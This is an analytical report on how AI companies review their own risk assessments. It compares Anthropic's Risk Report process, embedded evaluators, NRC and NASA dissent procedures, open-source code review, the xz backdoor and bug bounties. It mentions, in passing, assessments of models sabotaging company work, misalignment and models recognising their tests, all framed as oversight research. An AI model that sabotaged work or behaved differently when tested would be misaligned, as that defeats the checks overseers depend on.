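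The evidence for all this is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75 percent of those who knew the three-lines arrangement said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But an AI company needs to reduce actual risk, and managers can perceive less risk because an audit reassured them.

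Schuett also accepts that auditors cause delays, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He reviews older criticisms too, including that risk specialists may not realize they see only what the builders choose to show them. Auditors may have the same problem if they work mainly from documents. Employees outside the project can help because they have seen the systems for themselves.

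When he wrote, no developer of the most advanced models seemed to have an internal audit function. In 2025 the EU Code made having an internal audit function part of its standard way to comply, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) described how companies might set one up. But that November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no mention of internal or external audit in Meta's or xAI's safety framework. Audits under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks mainly concerned security.

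Auditors also need directors who will act on their reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave nine of twelve developers 10 percent or less for oversight by a board risk committee, and gave OpenAI 90 percent.

### Independence from management

The obvious objection is that executives won't choose a committee that gets in their way. Defenders of committees have several remedies, most of which are meant to stop people from appointing, removing or paying the members who review their projects.

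Fixed terms let a member object without immediately losing her seat. They help less if the executives she may oppose decide whether to renew her term, as at OpenAI. Schuett and colleagues would therefore allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of how a member decided a case. A company could also appoint each member for one long, nonrenewable term.

The company's board of directors, or a special committee it sets up, could appoint the first members, who would then choose their successors. This keeps executives out of later appointments, though members may pick people who share their blind spots. The first appointments matter a great deal. Google announced an external AI council in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after staff petitioned against two controversial members.

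Members also need a way to make their disagreement hard for management to ignore. A board without legal power can publish its decisions, and its members can resign in protest. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first. The resignations drew attention to the plans but effectively ended the board. A right to publish dissents would let members object publicly without resigning.

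A dissent about an unreleased model may contain too much confidential information to publish outside the company, so its first readers would probably be staff. To judge whether the dissenter was right, they would also need to read the assessment she objected to.

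## The case for open reading with a named decision-maker

Under a third position, most of the staff can read a risk assessment and object to it, but a few named people decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and have to answer the objections. The engineer can still spot a problem involving her package server without getting a vote on biological weapons. The arrangement also makes the decision-makers accountable, because an executive who approves a project after replying to an objection in writing can't claim later that nobody warned her.

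How the executive handles comments matters as much as how many people read the assessment. Suppose 300 employees open an assessment and, between them, notice its flaw 95 percent of the time, but the executive looks properly into only one comment in four. The company then deals with the flaw 24 percent of the time. With six well-chosen reviewers who notice the flaw 47 percent of the time and get a proper hearing nine times in ten, it deals with the flaw 42 percent of the time. Requiring the executive to answer comments, as US agencies must answer significant public comments on a proposed regulation, should improve on the one in four, because it's hard to write a sensible reply about a package server without asking someone what the server does.

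If 200 comments each take half an hour to answer, the replies take 100 hours, so a company would need to group similar comments and require replies only to substantial objections. If the executive decides which objections are substantial, she can dismiss an awkward one as trivial, which is a reason to let the objector appeal to somebody else.

### Anthropic's rules, step by step

Among the large developers, Anthropic has published the rules that come closest to this design. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic prepares it in four steps:

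1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company seeks "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
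4. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. A company can use this kind of argument to justify almost anything its competitors are doing, so it makes sense to ask for approval from people who don't run the company.

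Sending the feedback to the directors and trustees as well gives it some force, even without a duty to answer it. A chief executive who overrides a serious objection knows that they may ask about it, and even a director who knows little about AI can see that an expert inside the company disagreed. However, the policy doesn't specify whether the directors and trustees get the original comments or a summary, and a summary could leave out the two lines about the package server.

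The policy also requires Anthropic to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular security clearance. Before July, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the unredacted report. According to the policy's changelog, the rule changed because some information may be both important to the assessment and so sensitive that fewer employees should have it, especially as the company grows.

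This is the committee defenders' argument about leaks, and it has persuaded a company that favours sharing. How much the restriction weakens the review depends on what Anthropic redacts and how it picks the 200 people who read the full version. If one employee in a company of 3,000 knows about a flaw, 200 readers chosen at random have a 1 in 15 chance of including her. If she isn't chosen, she has to spot the flaw in the redacted version. Removing the names of biological agents wouldn't hinder her, but if the network diagram is removed, she probably can't help.

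### What the rules leave out

Staff have no guaranteed chance to read the report before the decision. The second step calls for internal feedback but doesn't specify how many people should give it, who they are or how long they have. The sharing rule applies only to final reports. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy by consulting a dozen specialists, getting the chief executive's approval, and only then showing the report to everyone else.

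The policy doesn't require anyone to answer an objection. The company may use feedback to improve the report and must pass the feedback on, but an employee who gave feedback may never learn what the chief executive thought of it. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

Timing is another problem, because Risk Reports don't come out with each new model and Anthropic may start using one between reports. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the four steps apply only to full Risk Reports. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still appear reasonable. In the sealed-test example, the engineer might first see the diagram weeks after the test began,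 though her comment would still help with the next test.

Employees can report violations of the policy, anonymously if they like. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. In February 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). But, as at OpenAI, neither channel covers mere disagreement about the risk.

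Under the policy, readers of the unredacted report can raise concerns if the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic must get a full external review when a report is redacted that heavily and also covers a model able to automate AI research. The company's leaders and the Trust have the final say on whether the redactions go that far, and any of them can trigger the review.

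### Feedback that changed something

Anthropic's practice has sometimes gone further than these rules. In 2025 it wrote a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Anthropic (2025), technical employees in general could read the passages it removed from the public version. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for holes in the company's safety arguments, formally reviewed the draft, as did the outside evaluator METR. METR (2025) reports that it received the unredacted report and the internal team's draft review, and that it interviewed key employees.

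Both groups agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic wrote that the drafting and reviews had led it to "substantially revise" its threat models, which describe how harm could happen. This is good evidence that criticism from inside a company can change an assessment. But the critics Anthropic credits were assigned to review the report and had extra evidence and time to study it. In the published account, Anthropic doesn't credit any change to an employee who just read the report and noticed something.

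A review of the February 2026 Risk Report had a similar effect. METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and reviewed the anticipated changes separately. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, though it recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff use the models. A committee that only had to approve or reject the report could have approved it because the conclusion was probably right, leaving the weak argument in place for the next model.

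Anthropic's *Risk Report* also shows how a flaw can survive wide sharing. The February edition (2026) lists real-time filters among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with manual vetting of users who are exempt from the filters. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms where Anthropic collected human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but for many the vetting included no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated weapon-makers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the problem could only be found later by going back to the raw transcripts.

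As with the package server, the people who ran the feedback platforms could have known something that the report's writers didn't. Under the rules at the time, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to receive the unredacted report, yet the gap stayed open for weeks after the report came out. Perhaps nobody who understood the setting read that part of the report, or perhaps someone did and that led Anthropic to close the gap in April. Such cases would be more informative if Anthropic published how it discovered each error in its Risk Reports and whether an employee had already pointed it out.

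Anthropic also has its AI model Claude review the company's assessment of misalignment risk, in a section of the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). A model can read every page, whereas employees may get bored or leave the reading to a colleague. But it is a poor choice as the only reviewer of an argument that models like it are safe, and it can consider the package server only if someone has written down the details where it can find them.

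### Formal dissent at two US agencies

For more than forty years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has had a procedure for answering staff who disagree with it. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a Differing Professional Opinion, which explains the disagreement and what could go wrong if the agency is mistaken. A senior manager appoints a three-person panel, usually including someone from a list the employee proposes. The panel investigates and reports to the manager, who decides and gives the employee the reasons in writing. The employee can then appeal to a higher official. Under a separate procedure, called non-concurrence, staff can object to a document before the agency issues it.

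Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive the shaking that nearby faults might produce. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. But people who had studied his argument explained to him why he lost, and the agency released the file so that outsiders could judge the answer. An Anthropic employee who objects to a Risk Report has no right to such an explanation or to have the file released.

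To use the procedure, an employee has to write a formal case and then defend it against the agency's settled view. In a typical year, only a handful of the agency's thousands of staff do so. That could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements informally, or that many people with doubts keep quiet. Staff surveys give some support to the second explanation, since a sizeable minority of employees were unsure they could raise a differing view without hurting their careers. Employees with that fear get little from a procedure that gives written answers only to those who file.

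NASA changed how it handles dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers never obtained them. The engineers had found a possible flaw but had no dependable way to make someone deal with it. The board that investigated the accident recommended giving control of the shuttle's technical requirements, and any exceptions to them, to a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

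NASA now separates the managers who run a project from the technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who report through their own chain. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their positions, and take them to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. A project manager may go ahead in the meantime, but has to inform the level above.

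In 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled dissenters to launch the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety had both recommended against launching because more foam might break off the fuel tank. Griffin publicly defended his decision, arguing that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials put their objections on record but didn't appeal, and Discovery returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove who was right about the risk, but it was clear who had accepted it and who had objected.

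NASA's arrangement addresses a weakness in Anthropic's. The Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a technical authority, but the policy doesn't require the officer to be free of commercial or research duties, or to report to anyone other than the chief executive. A named decision-maker under pressure to release a model can read and answer every objection and still approve the release.

### Outside readers with inside access

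In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they would let embedded assessors work inside the company. These are outside evaluators who read internal material with some of an employee's access. The company can't fire them, and they can publish their disagreement.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* in 2026. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, Apollo argues, when some of the worst risks may already have arisen inside the company. Many risks depend as much on procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo says that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the hack of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

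Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a different reason. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. It has given a METR team "employee-like access" and is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk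 Report* (2026), although it made no redactions.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) set out Apollo's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms.

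| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documentation |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
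| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, but pays it only for computing and office costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings directly, rather than through the executives it oversees.

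Critics object most to the limits on talking to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to OpenAI's staff. Employees "tell you what you're missing", she said. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

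These limits matter because six outsiders, like a committee of six, won't know about the package server until someone tells them. The engineer is unlikely to tell them if the company has to join the conversation, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI in October. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

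Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its plan. The ban on vetoes answers part of his criticism, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work in its offices.

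The first results show what such assessors can do and where the redactions cause problems. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee who read the report might have reached the same view, but would have had more trouble telling the public.

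Readers outside Anthropic can't fully check METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

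Full access didn't remove the uncertainty either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. When evidence is this ambiguous, a company may gain more from making its decision-makers explain which interpretation they chose, and why, than from adding readers. The Responsible Scaling Policy calls for external reviewers to publish the reasons for any disagreement with a Risk Report, but it doesn't require Anthropic to reply.

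## Whether more readers find more faults: code review and open-source software

For decades, programmers have let large groups of people read their work. Much of the reading happens on public mailing lists or in tools that log every comment, so researchers can see how many people respond and what they notice. The best-known argument for the practice is Raymond's claim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. He called it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system.

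In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond describes how Torvalds published new versions of Linux often, sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. Each user ran the software slightly differently and so tested different parts of it. A bug that might have taken the core developers months to track down could be obvious to a user with the right tools. Extra helpers also added little overhead, because they had to coordinate only with the developer in charge. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge".

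Raymond's argument is therefore largely about people who use software, as OpenAI's staff used the model for long-running tasks, rather than people who only read a document. His evidence is also thin. He argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux may have held up because Torvalds was unusually good at avoiding bugs, or because cautious users could stay on a stable version.

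### How a code review runs

In a code review, other programmers read a proposed change, usually before it joins the shared code. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe the process at Google, using logs of about nine million changes along with interviews and a survey:

1. The author writes a change, looks over the results of automatic checks, and sends it to one or more reviewers. A tool suggests people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files.
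2. The reviewers comment on particular lines.
3. The author deals with each unresolved comment by altering the code or replying.
4. A reviewer records approval, and the author can then add the change to the shared code. Google requires approval from an owner of that part of the code if the author isn't one.

This process has a named owner and a duty to answer objections. A Google engineer who objects to a twenty-line change can expect a reply, unlike an Anthropic employee who objects to a Risk Report.

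Many open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read, have used a more open process. A developer emails a proposed change to a mailing list with hundreds of subscribers, any of whom may respond. This could fail if everyone ignored the email or if uninformed people dragged out the discussion. Rigby and Storey looked for these problems by examining hundreds of reviews in five well-known projects and interviewing experienced developers. Aranda (2011) reports in *Understanding Broadcast Based Peer Review on Open Source Projects* that they found the process works well in practice.

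### Hundreds of readers, two reviewers

Very few of the people who receive a change respond to it. Rigby and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, counted the replies in six projects that used mailing lists, including Linux and the Apache web server. In five of the six, a typical change that got any review before joining the shared code had two reviewers. Companies that choose their reviewers have ended up with similar numbers:

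| Projects | Who hears about a change | Reviewers who take part in a typical review |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, Apache and similar projects | Everyone on the mailing list | Two before the change joins the shared code, or one if review comes afterwards |
| Microsoft's Bing, Office and SQL Server | Three or four people the author invites | Two |
| Google | The chosen reviewers, though others may comment | One |

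The mailing-list figures don't count people who read a change, found nothing wrong and stayed silent. Even so, they suggest that open review works mainly by matching each change with the right people. Developers told Rigby and Storey that they review code that interests them and falls within their expertise. A change sent to 500 people still gets two reviewers, but its author doesn't have to know in advance who they should be. An AI company would want the same benefit from showing the engineer an assessment that depends on her package server.

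However, matching often fails. Research that Rigby and colleagues cite found that 28 to 46 percent of contributors outside the core group had their changes ignored. Only 2 to 5 percent of reviews began more than a week after the author posted the change, so a change that gets no early reply will rarely get one later. Meta has tried to reduce such delays by making one reviewer responsible.

If nobody reviews a proposed change to Linux, it normally stays out of the shared code and can't do any harm, whereas an AI project will probably go ahead even if nobody comments on its risk assessment. An AI company could copy the safer default by requiring the owner of each system that an assessment relies on to confirm the claims about it before the project starts.

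At Google, about 5 percent of code changes receive comments from someone other than the author and the approvers. Some of those people may have been invited to comment, so the share with unsolicited comments could be lower. At 20,000 changes per working day, 5 percent is about 1,000 changes a day. But an AI company might write only a dozen major assessments a year, and at the same rate most of them would get no such comment. Employees would probably pay more attention to an assessment of a new frontier model than to an ordinary code change, but nobody knows how much more.

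It isn't clear how much reviewers beyond the first two add. At Microsoft, reviews with more active participants had only slightly more comments. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that comments did increase with the number of reviewers, though larger changes attract more of both. In an experiment at the telecommunications company Lucent, two reviewers found as many defects as four. If each reviewer had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a given defect, a pair would find it 51 percent of the time and a group of four 76 percent. The equal results suggest that the reviewers tended to notice the same things, or that each looked less carefully in a larger group.

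### What reviewers notice

When researchers surveyed 873 developers and testers at Microsoft, 44 percent ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments, only 14 percent were about defects. Twice as many suggested improvements such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about fairly simple errors in logic, six were about high-level problems and five were about security.

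The developers' answers suggest why. A reviewer has to understand what the code is for and what else depends on it to find a serious defect, but not to spot bad formatting. Ninety-one percent said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. One senior developer had seen people comment on formatting while missing security problems.

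A survey of Google developers by Sadowski and colleagues found something similar. All 44 respondents agreed that code review is valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Google introduced review mainly so that people could understand each other's code. Review also spreads knowledge. On the three Microsoft projects, it at least doubled the number of files a typical developer had worked with.

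An AI company could get this benefit even from an assessment that nobody criticizes. If the engineer learns that a safety argument depends on her package server, she can warn the safety team before she changes how it works. But a company that invites comments from all its staff should expect most comments to be about wording, and it will need someone who can spot a comment about the server among them.

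### Whether reviewed code has fewer faults

Counting comments doesn't show whether the finished software is better. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared reviews with the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. It covered four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. It controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size and its earlier defects.

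Components with more of their changes reviewed tended to have fewer defects, but the effect was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, 90 percent of all components had every change reviewed, as did 87 percent of the components that turned out to have defects. Knowing that every change in a component had been reviewed was therefore of little help in predicting whether it had defects.

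How people reviewed the code mattered more. McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components in which every change had been reviewed. They measured how often authors approved their own changes, how often approval came faster than 200 lines an hour, and how often nobody discussed the change. Lack of discussion predicted defects in all three releases they could test. In one release of Qt, their model estimated five extra defects in a typical component if authors alone approved at least 84 percent of its changes. McIntosh's follow-up study, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality.

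These are correlations in three projects, and teams that skip discussion may be careless in other ways. But they suggest that an AI company learns little from knowing that 300 employees opened an assessment, and more from knowing how long they spent on it, whether anyone questioned a claim, and whether those people knew the systems involved.

### Too many cooks

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's law against the opposite worry, that code suffers when too many people work on it. They compared the number of developers who had changed each file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the vulnerabilities later found in it. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) gives a fuller account, covering 10,454 files that 557 developers changed over 16 months. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed,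 44 percent were vulnerable, compared with 3 percent of the rest. In slides that cover the kernel and two other projects, Williams (2020) uses a lower threshold and reports that files with six or more developers were four times as likely to be vulnerable.

Critics of open review could easily misuse this result. Meneely counted authors, and every author who changes a file can add a flaw to it, but reading a risk assessment can't make a model more dangerous. Files with many authors also tend to change more often. The vulnerable kernel files had averaged 14 changes each, compared with four for the others. And Meneely could count only discovered vulnerabilities. If Raymond is right, people discover more of the flaws in files that attract a lot of attention, which makes those files look worse.

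Another of Meneely's results fits the case for open review better. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if they connected groups of developers who otherwise worked separately. The sealed test system had the same weakness because it depended on another team's server.

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) counted reviewers instead of authors. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, files with more reviewers were also more likely to be vulnerable. This challenges Raymond more directly, but the extra reviewers may have been brought in because the files already seemed risky. At Microsoft, for example, authors sometimes invited more reviewers because a change looked risky.

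The same study found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped fix vulnerabilities before. That supports the defenders of expert committees, at least for flaws that take special skill to recognize. The package server flaw is different because the engineer only needs to know what her own server does to recognize it.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In 2012 its developers released a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But the code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption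 keys.

One developer reviewed the code containing the Heartbleed bug before it was added to OpenSSL. Anyone could then read the code, but the bug remained for about two years until a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently. It became public in April 2014. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although companies all over the world depended on it.

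Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. His explanation was that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The foundation responded with a programme in which technology companies paid people to work on important but neglected software. Paying for reports of flaws is another way to attract readers.

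Heartbleed shows that the *n* in the formula for finding flaws has to be the number of people who read the relevant lines. Millions could have read OpenSSL's code, but for two years almost none looked closely at the missing check. The bug doesn't show that secrecy would have been safer. The Linux Foundation's *Combating Cyber Threats* argues that openness made a quick fix possible, and that flaws in closed software can also go unnoticed for long periods. Openness also let both outside teams examine OpenSSL without asking permission.

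### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring how fast some software ran. He noticed that logging in to a remote computer took about half a second longer than it should and used a surprising amount of processing power. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. Freund traced both problems to xz, a small file-compression tool included in many versions of Linux, and found that someone had hidden a backdoor in it. The backdoor would have let its creator run commands on a large number of servers worldwide.

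The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years contributing useful work to xz. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and could then approve changes. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packages Jia Tan released but not in the public code repository, so even a careful reader of the repository could have missed them. When Freund exposed the backdoor about five weeks after its release, it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones.

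The xz case is good evidence for open review. Freund had no duty to inspect xz, and no committee would have thought to ask a database engineer about it. He could trace the problem because he had access to the code. The official reviewers couldn't have protected the project, since one of them was the attacker. An AI company faces a similar danger if the people who control an assessment want to hide something, as in the coup scenario.

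But Freund first noticed the backdoor by running software, much as Raymond would have predicted, and he might not have noticed it if the attacker had made it faster. Nobody knows how many backdoors have gone unnoticed. An AI company that wants similar discoveries should let staff question an assessment when something looks strange in their daily work, even months after the assessment was approved.

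### AI reviewers

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code from a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a vulnerability he already knew about. The model found it in 8 runs, and in 28 it reported a flaw that didn't exist. When Heelan gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the known vulnerability only once, but it also found a new one.

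With an 8 percent chance per run, a hundred independent runs would almost certainly find the flaw. Someone would then have to separate 8 correct reports from 28 wrong ones, which takes expertise that the company was already short of. Repeated runs of one model also share its blind spots, so more runs won't find a flaw that the model can't recognize.

Models have become much better at this since then. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human readers had missed it even though the code was public. For flaws that a model can recognize from the code alone, a company may now gain more from another AI reviewer than from another hundred employees.

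AI has also given human reviewers more to read. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98 percent more changes, while reviews took 91 percent longer. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the delays, but twice as many changes with the same number of reviewers will mean longer waits or hastier approvals. Risk assessments could also face slower or hastier review if AI makes it easy to write 300 pages where people used to write 100.

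### What carries over to risk assessments

A programmer who reports a bug can usually show it to the author by running the code. This keeps arguments short and lets a newcomer correct an expert. The engineer could prove her point about the package server the same way. A company can make more of its claims checkable by attaching the configuration files and test records behind them, which AI reviewers could also use.

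An employee who suspects that a model recognized its tests can't prove it the way Freund could prove that the backdoor existed, because the model may also recognize any further tests. The studies of code review therefore provide little evidence about whether open review would improve this part of an assessment.

Programmers also learn about many of the bugs that reviewers missed when users run into them. McIntosh and colleagues could compare good and bad reviews only because developers had recorded what went wrong after each release. A risk assessment may be badly wrong without a disaster following, since most of the disasters it considers are unlikely in any given year. An AI company could instead plant known errors in practice assessments and count how many its committee and its wider staff each find. This would measure how well they find flaws, but not how well they judge the remaining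 risk.

Reviewers also give fewer useful comments on large changes, so developers at Google try to keep changes small. The typical one alters 24 lines. An employee who receives a complete Risk Report may give up before reaching the sentence about her server. The company could instead show her which claims have changed since the last report and which of those depend on systems she runs.

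## Whether rewards bring useful reports: bug bounty programs

Almost nobody read OpenSSL's code closely for two years. Companies that want more people to check their own software often run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who report security flaws. Programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so if a hundred people notice the same one, each has a reason to report it quickly instead of assuming somebody else will.

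### From report to payment

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe how Google's programs work:

1. Google publishes rules that set out which products a program covers and the most it will pay for each kind of flaw.
2. An outside researcher finds a flaw and submits a report.
3. Google's security engineers check the report, rate how serious the flaw is, and pass anything that needs fixing to the team responsible for the product. This sorting is called triage.
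4. Reviewers set the reward. They may pay less if the flaw would be hard to exploit, or more if the report is especially good.
5. The product team fixes the flaw.

Every report therefore goes to someone whose job is to assess it. This is a lot of work, though, because most of the reports Google receives don't lead it to a bug.

### What the money buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 rewards for flaws in Firefox. Flaws reported through the bounty programs made up 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities listed in Google's security advisories for Chrome and 24 percent of those in Mozilla's for Firefox.

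Chrome's bug bounty program cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Researchers estimated that a developer on a browser security team costs about $500 a day, so each program cost about as much as one employee. Google paid 371 rewards for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive employee found 263 flaws. Mozilla paid 148 rewards, while its most productive employee found 48 flaws, according to Network Computing.

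This comparison understates the cost of bounties. Mozilla paid a fixed $3,000 per flaw, so the $570,000 covers only 190 rewards and not the staff who read and checked the reports. The bounties also missed about three quarters of the vulnerabilities that the companies patched, and one Google employee found about 70 percent as many flaws as all the paid outsiders together. But the typical recipient earned only one reward, so a bounty can evidently collect single findings from many people. The engineer's knowledge of her package server would be one such finding.

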